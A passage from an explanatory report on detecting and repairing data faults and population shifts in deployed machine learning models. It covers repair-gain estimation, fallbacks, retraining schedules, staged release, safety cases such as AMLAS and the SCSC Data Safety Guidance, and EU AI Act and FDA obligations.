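| Changed mapping, such as payment codes | Source values alongside the features | Convert the reference source values as the current pipeline does |
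| Workflow update | Version used for each row | Assign versions at their current rates and convert the source values accordingly |

Next, the test reweights the reference records to match the current population, using only variables A that the faults have not affected:

w = P_E(A) / P_R(A).

For example, if the activity features are faulty, A might contain age, country and payment method. If a join has failed at random, A can also include the features of the rows that matched. The reweighting is correct only if the reference data include all the current values of A, and if the other features and the outcome still depend on A as they did before.

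The model then scores the altered reference records, and the known labels show how well it does. To estimate the benefit of a repair, the engineer runs the test again with one fault removed. Let V be the model's performance, G_E the current population and M_E the current state of the pipeline. The repair gain for fault j is

V(G_E, M_E with j repaired) − V(G_E, M_E).

The population used to test a repair matters because a fault may harm some groups more than others. Suppose a broken join raises the music service's error from 5% to 7% for long-standing subscribers and from 20% to 40% for recent ones. With the original mix of 90% long-standing and 10% recent subscribers, repairing the join would reduce total error by 3.8 percentage points. After the campaign changes the mix to 60/40, the same repair would reduce it by 9.2 points. An engineer who tested the repair on reference data without reweighting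 it to the new mix would underestimate the benefit and might fix something else first.

The researchers tested the method on the twelve public TableShift datasets, a music service's cancellation records, New York taxi trips and LendingClub loans. They varied the mix of populations in TableShift and split the other datasets by date, then added faults of known size. For example, joins failed for 25% or 50% of rows, and activity snapshots went without a refresh for 7 or 14 days. These are the average errors in the estimated F1 score, in percentage points, for some of the cases:

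| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Reproduce both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Cancellations, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Cancellations, stale snapshot | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Loan defaults, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes gave the lowest error in 27 of the 30 combinations of dataset, fault family and performance measure. The exceptions were the AUC for cancellations with stale snapshots, where importance weighting was slightly better, and the F1 score for loan defaults with missing values or changed computations. Even where the method was best, its errors could be large. Its F1 estimates for the cancellation model were typically off by 7 or 8 points, which makes them of limited help to an operator deciding whether the model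 is still good enough.

Estimates of the repair gain were more accurate. For missing values in the cancellation data, the average error was 1.6 F1 points when the test included the population change, 2.4 when it did not, and 3.3 with an assumed gain of zero. Including the population change reduced the average error for every dataset, fault family and measure.

The researchers injected all of these faults, and in the main experiments they assumed that the operator had identified each one correctly. In another experiment, they introduced four faults at once and specified only some of them to the method. Its error fell as they specified more of the faults, and even when they specified only the fault under repair, it predicted repair gains more accurately than assuming no gain. They did not test what happens when an engineer blames the wrong component. The pipelines also had few steps between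 source data and features, whereas real faults may pass through many tables.

### Five faults in a cancellation model

To show how the method might work in practice, Leest and colleagues followed a cancellation model through twelve weeks of past data with five injected faults. Labels arrived after 37 days, so an operator would have had to choose repairs without them.

In week 6, the join to the user profiles failed for a large share of rows, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting the payment codes would have helped most, according to both the estimate and the measured result. In week 9, correcting the units of some money amounts was by far the most valuable repair. The method identified it but underestimated the benefit. Without the population weights, the test gave the same repair a slightly negative value.

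By week 12, the activity snapshot was badly out of date, yet restoring it would have lowered the F1 score because the drop in recall outweighed the gain in precision. The snapshot may still be worth restoring, since the company might care more about precision, and a model that scores better with stale data may be doing so by accident.

The method also missed a sharp decline in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the previous week. The decline was in the original data, before the researchers added any faults, and they did not establish its cause. Concept drift is one possible explanation, because the method cannot reproduce a change in the relation between the unaffected variables and the outcome. An operator who relied on the estimate alone would have learned of the decline only when the labels arrived.

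### Limiting the damage

An operator often has to act before anyone has found the cause. The simplest response is to refuse the input and return "no score available" to the application instead of a number. This works when few cases are affected and a person can decide them instead. It would be impractical if the music service had 10,000 subscriptions expiring each day and a join failed for half of them, because reviewing 5,000 cases at five minutes each would take about 417 hours for each day's scores.

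A fallback takes over when the operator does not trust the model's input or output. It may be a simple rule, an earlier model, or a model that omits the suspect feature. It fails if it depends on the same broken data. For example, if a failed join fills the play count with zeros, a rule that sends a discount to everyone with zero plays will also fail, but a rule based on payment history could still work. Fallbacks also become outdated, so the team should test them on recent labelled data before an emergency. In an emergency, the engineer can run the fallback and the main model on the same altered reference data and use whichever does better.

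Rollback means returning to the last version known to work, as Cloudflare did with its feature file. It suits faults caused by a recent change to the code, settings or model. It cannot fix a population change, and rolling back the model alone does not repair its inputs. If a model retrains every day and a data fault began five days ago, yesterday's version was also trained on faulty data, so the engineer must return to a version from before the fault. The model and the pipeline also have to match. A model trained on listening time in seconds will give wrong scores if someone rolls the pipeline back to a version that uses minutes.

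### Repairing the past, recalibrating and retraining

After repairing a pipeline, engineers may backfill the affected period by recomputing its features from the original data and replacing the faulty values, so that the next model can learn from correct examples. Backfilling is impossible if the original events are missing, for instance because the app never logged them. It can also introduce a new inconsistency if the recomputed features include events that arrived after the prediction, so engineers should apply the same time limits as in a point-in-time join. Old alerts and accuracy figures still reflect the faulty values until someone recalculates them too, and Naveed and colleagues list this as an open problem. Backfilling does not undo past decisions. For example, some customers may have renewed because the fault gave them a discount.

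Recalibration maps a model's scores to new probabilities without changing the model itself. It suits label shift, such as when an infection becomes rarer. It adjusts only a few numbers, so it needs far fewer labels than retraining. But a correction that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged, so it cannot help a model that now ranks people wrongly. After the failed join, recalibrating "zero plays" to a 20% risk of leaving would be right on average but wrong for both inactive and active customers. It would also have to be undone once the join worked again, as would retraining on the faulty data.

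Retraining suits a lasting change in the population if the pipeline works and there are enough new labels. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, reports that updating clinical models when a monitor detected drift significantly improved their performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The shifts included changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests. Some of these may have come from how hospitals measured patients rather than from the patients themselves, so the study does not show that population change alone caused the drift. Retraining does not help if the outcome has simply become harder to predict. If a disruption is temporary, the retrained model may be out of date by the time it goes live.

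### On a schedule or after an alarm

Retraining takes computing and staff time, so an operator has to decide how often to retrain. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of keeping an old model, and points out that frequent retraining may bring only marginal gains. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) combines the two costs over a chosen period, which requires a forecast of how the current and future models will perform.

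Suppose retraining costs K, and the daily cost of the old model's extra errors grows by g each day. If the operator retrains every T days, the average daily cost is K/T + gT/2, which is lowest at

T = √(2K/g).

With K = $3,000 and g = $20, the best interval is about 17 days. Quadrupling the cost of retraining doubles the interval. This calculation assumes a steady decline. After a sudden change, the operator would want to retrain sooner.

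An alternative is to retrain only when a monitor raises an alarm. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs with a simple linear model. Each policy had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrains. One policy spread them evenly over time, another retrained when the recent error passed a threshold, and another used the ADWIN detector. On artificial data, models that stayed fixed between retrains had these average accuracies after the drift began:

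| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly performed best under sudden and gradual drift. The threshold policy performed best under recurring drift, but its advantage over the schedule was not statistically significant. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on real data about network attacks and loan defaults, though the tests used only three versions of each stream.

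The triggered policies did badly because they used their retraining budgets at the wrong time or left much of them unused. With quick deployment and a sudden drift, the threshold policy reacted to random errors and used its whole budget before the drift began. Slower deployment raised its accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the software could not start a new retrain while another was in progress, which left some of the budget for later. Under gradual drift, ADWIN used only about 30% of its budget. Schedules can also waste retrains. If training and deployment take 520 steps and a retrain is scheduled every 500, the software skips every second one.

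How the model learned between retrains mattered more than the retraining policy. When the model updated itself after every labelled example, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, by criteria Dasari set beforehand. But the simulation supplied every label immediately, whereas lenders and subscription companies have to wait for theirs. It also measured accuracy under a fixed limit on retrains and gave no credit for unused ones, which puts a cautious policy at a disadvantage.

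*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), a paper about Amazon's own monitoring product, reports an earlier experiment in which retraining triggered by errors balanced error against the number of retrains better than retraining at regular intervals. That test used one artificial environment and penalised every retrain, so it does not directly contradict Dasari's results. For a model that stays fixed between retrains, a schedule seems a reasonable default if labels are available and retraining takes few resources. The schedule still needs data checks, because a scheduled job will otherwise retrain on data from a broken join.

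### Shadow running and gradual release

A new model or a repaired pipeline can introduce new faults, so many teams test it on live data before relying on it. Ten of the practitioners in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described releasing changes in stages. Some began with a shadow stage, running the new version alongside the old one. One engineer used this stage to measure the effect of new features without exposing users to them.

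Shadow running can reveal missing features, slow responses and unexpected differences between the two versions' scores, but not how people would respond to the new version's decisions. If the new model would send a user a discount and the old one wouldn't, the shadow records show only whether she renewed without it. The practitioners therefore didn't consider shadow running a substitute for later stages, in which a small share of real users receives the new version.

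Large faults show up quickly in a small stage, but subtle ones take longer to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%, the music service needs about 3,800 users on each version. If 1% of its 10,000 daily predictions come from the new model, reaching that number takes 38 days, and the last outcomes may arrive 37 days after that. At 10%, this takes about four days, but a possible fault affects ten times as many users a day. The service should choose these users at random, because people who volunteer or update their apps early may behave differently from the rest.

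Some teams also keep a group for whom the model makes predictions but triggers no action. Two of the focus groups reported doing this, and the outcomes showed them what would have happened without the model. Two others could not do this because of regulation or the risk of losses. A hospital, for example, cannot easily ignore warnings about a random group of patients to learn whether the warnings were right.

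## Data faults in safety cases, standards and law

Before deploying a model whose wrong predictions could injure someone, engineers have to plan how they will look for the cause of bad data and how they will respond. With a music service's model, they can work out both after the bad data arrives.

### Treating lost data as a hazard

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from a professional network, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), lists 24 properties of data, such as completeness, timeliness and correct sequence. A hazard typically arises when data lose a property that their use depends on. A month-old road map may be timely enough for planning a route but not for avoiding roadworks.

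To find these hazards, a team asks what would happen if each flow of data were absent, late, wrong, duplicated or out of order. The method comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which applies a fixed list of guidewords to every part of a design. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* suggests similar words for medical systems, including "incorrect", "omission" and "late". For each hazard, the team then chooses a way to detect the fault, a safe response, and evidence that both work.

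Take a car's road-sign detector, the running example in Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. Suppose the camera sends 20 frames a second:

| Frames are | Possible result | Detection | Safe response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Car sees no sign | No frame for 150 milliseconds | Slow down, use map and other sensors | Test drives with camera unplugged |
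| Late | Car places sign too far ahead | Capture time is too old | Discard frame, slow down if delay persists | Tests with added delays |
| Wrong | Detector misses or misreads sign | Check for black frames, test image at start-up | Treat frame as absent | Tests with black frames and swapped colours |
| Duplicated | Old view passes for a current one | Frame number does not advance | Discard, treat repeats as absent frames | Replayed drives with frozen frames |
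| Out of order | Approaching sign seems to recede | Frame number goes backwards | Discard older frame | Replayed drives with shuffled frames |

The frame number has to come from the camera's sensor. If software adds it later, the number may keep advancing while the picture is frozen.

The team also has to work out how quickly the system must react. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, and braking at 5 m/s² takes 13.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 19 metres. If the detector can read a stop sign from 40 metres, the car has (40 − 19)/13.9 ≈ 1.5 seconds to detect a fault and start braking. A timeout of 150 milliseconds uses a tenth of that. A statistical test on a window of 64 frames would take 3.2 seconds, which is too slow for this hazard, but it could still reveal a lens that gets dirtier over several weeks.

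### When the checks themselves fall short

Discarding bad data is safe only for a limited time. SCSC describes a HAZOP from 2020 in which the team had planned for the system to reject bad data but had not considered what would happen if it kept doing so. In the camera example, the car travels 0.7 metres per discarded frame, so after 100 in a row it has driven about 70 metres without a usable picture. The design therefore also needs a limit on consecutive rejections.

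In another SCSC case, a faulty transmitter filled a data link between several safety-critical systems with random noise. The receivers checked each message against short codes calculated from its contents, but the designers had intended these checks for occasional errors. Several noise messages a second passed as valid, which could have been lethal. For example, if a receiver uses an 8-bit code, a random message passes by chance one time in 256, so about four pass each second if 1,000 arrive. The other 996 fail, so an alarm based on the share of rejected messages would detect the fault almost immediately.

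### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system may run, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and light. It approximates the population for which the developers have evidence that the system works.

Tests help to set the limits of a component's safe scope. Paterson and colleagues describe adding increasing amounts of fog to images until a sign detector no longer meets its safety requirement. In their illustrative plot, this happens at a fog level of 0.5, so the detector meets the requirement if fog stays below that level in normal operation. They also call for monitors that identify when the component is outside its safe scope.

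A monitor needs a margin for measurement error and for the time it takes to hand over control. Suppose a detector is reliable when visibility is at least 100 metres, the visibility sensor can be wrong by 20 metres, and visibility can fall by 2 metres a second during a 15-second handover. The car should then begin the handover when the measured visibility falls to

100 + 20 + 2 × 15 = 150 metres.

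The measurement should not depend on the component that might fail. If the monitor estimates fog from the same camera, and that camera freezes on an image of a clear road, the monitor will keep showing good visibility.

A system can also fail when every listed condition is met, for example if a town introduces a new sign design or an update swaps two colour channels. Tests for single unusual inputs may catch some of these cases, but they did poorly enough in the earlier results that a safety argument should not depend on them alone.

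### AMLAS and the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. The method has six stages, which cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It is mainly for models that learn from labelled data before release, rather than for large language models.

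At the deployment stage, the team records its assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and the distribution of inputs. It then checks these assumptions against the real platform, tests the integrated component and assembles the safety argument. In the road-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library than the one used in training. This library stores the model's weights at lower precision, which may reduce accuracy even if every camera frame is correct. The team therefore has to repeat its verification tests on the car's hardware.

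Paterson and colleagues divide monitoring after deployment into two activities. The first, online monitoring, compares the component's performance with its safety requirements while it runs, so that the system can switch to another component or mode if necessary. This is difficult for a road-sign detector, for example, because the correct labels are not available while the car is driving. The monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as disagreement between the detector and a map, and the map may be out of date.

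In offline monitoring, people review whether the safety requirements still suit the way an organisation uses the system. When AMLAS was applied to a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, problems during deployment led the team to revise its hazard analysis. One newly identified hazard was a correct positive result with an "under-annotated tissue map". An accuracy figure based only on positive and negative results would count such a case as a success.

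### The Data Safety Guidance and ISO/PAS 8800

AMLAS deals with one learned component, while the *Data Safety Guidance* applies to data throughout a safety-related system. Version 4.0, issued in February 2026, separates what organisations "shall" do to claim conformance from what they "should" do unless they can justify an exception. They shall, for example:

- assess the effects of missing and hidden data
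- analyse which failures of key data properties could cause safety risks
- consider how the system will withstand unknowns in the data
- monitor the system's behaviour "at appropriate intervals throughout its life"
- watch for changes in use and reassess safety where necessary

The amount of evidence needed under the SCSC guidance depends on how much the data contribute to the system's risk. The guidance supplements other standards and does not create legal duties. A separate SCSC document on autonomous systems includes the objective that "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." This objective covers both data faults and population changes, but a team has to define which inputs count as inconsistent and what tolerating them means.

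The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It covers development and deployment, including safety requirements, data quality and completeness, designs that limit the effects of failures, and the evidence needed for a safety argument. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

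ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two standards that divide vehicle hazards in a way that resembles the distinction between data faults and population changes. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera connection. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't capable enough, such as when the camera works but the detector can't handle fog. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with standards of this kind, because evidence about one component cannot show that the whole vehicle is safe.

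### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main technical duties on providers of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or selecting job applicants, and some systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A model that decides which music subscribers get a discount would not normally be high-risk.

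The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be designed to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, so a provider has to consider broken pipelines as well as changed populations. Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans, among other measures, to achieve robustness.

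Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime and use them to evaluate whether it still complies (SpringLex, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*, 2024). The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

A 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk requirements. It entered into force on 27 July. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) give these dates:

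| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance, with a template, on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for Annex III uses (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for AI in Annex I products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

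The postponement applies to the sections that contain Article 15 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 72 is in another chapter, so it formally began to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect until the classification rules apply, because its duty covers only high-risk systems.

Unless it is intended for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. If a lender's applicant population changes and its old model becomes less accurate, that decline alone would not bring the model under the Act, because its design has not changed. Replacing the model to restore accuracy might do so, depending on how regulators interpret "significant changes".

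These articles mostly do not apply directly to cars, because separate vehicle laws govern them, so the dates above are not direct deadlines for the road-sign detector. The EU intends to add requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 to those vehicle laws.

### The US position on medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI devices in December 2024.

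Such a plan could allow a manufacturer to retrain a model with data from new hospitals, provided the new version passes the agreed tests. It does not allow every change that seems useful after an alarm. If a failed data connection caused the alarm, retraining within the plan may comply with the rules but still be the wrong repair.

The FDA's position on monitoring was less settled in 2025. In January it issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers describe their plans for monitoring performance after release. In September it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect changes in it. Neither document created a binding duty. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions under general device law, but a gradual loss of accuracy may go unreported if nobody recognises it as a malfunction.

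### Missing thresholds and thin evidence

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses terms such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "as resilient as possible", which allow the same text to cover a loan model and a cancer detector. These terms don't specify how far accuracy may fall or how soon a provider must notice. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, which gives monitors a baseline, but it sets no permitted drop. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions and connect their analysis to the development of standards and measurement methods.

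A provider could derive a limit on detection time from the harm it is prepared to accept:

extra errors = cases per day × rise in error rate × (days to detect + days to respond).

Suppose a hospital tool reads 200 scans a day and a shift raises its error rate from 10% to 12%, causing four extra errors a day. If the hospital can accept at most 40 extra errors and needs five days to respond, it has five days to detect the shift, during which the tool reads only 1,000 scans. Even if doctors could label all of them immediately, a test at the 5% level would detect the rise only slightly more than half the time. The hospital would have to accept more errors, accept more false alarms or switch to a fallback faster, and the legal texts do not specify which.

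There is little published evidence on how often monitors catch shifts in regulated products. Paterson and colleagues list uses of AMLAS for sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and emergency braking for pedestrians, and say they are still evaluating the method. These uses show that teams can construct the safety arguments, but don't provide detection rates for monitors in service. The prostate-cancer case shows that experience after deployment can reveal a hazard the designers missed, which is different from a monitor detecting a changed distribution.

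The Toronto hospital study found that updating models after drift alarms improved their performance, but it did not test whether these legal duties work. For cars, the sensor-loss experiments measured the effects of deliberate faults, not how often monitors detect real ones on the road. Manufacturers could provide better evidence by publishing when each confirmed fault or shift began, when the monitor raised an alarm, and whether a person had noticed the problem first.
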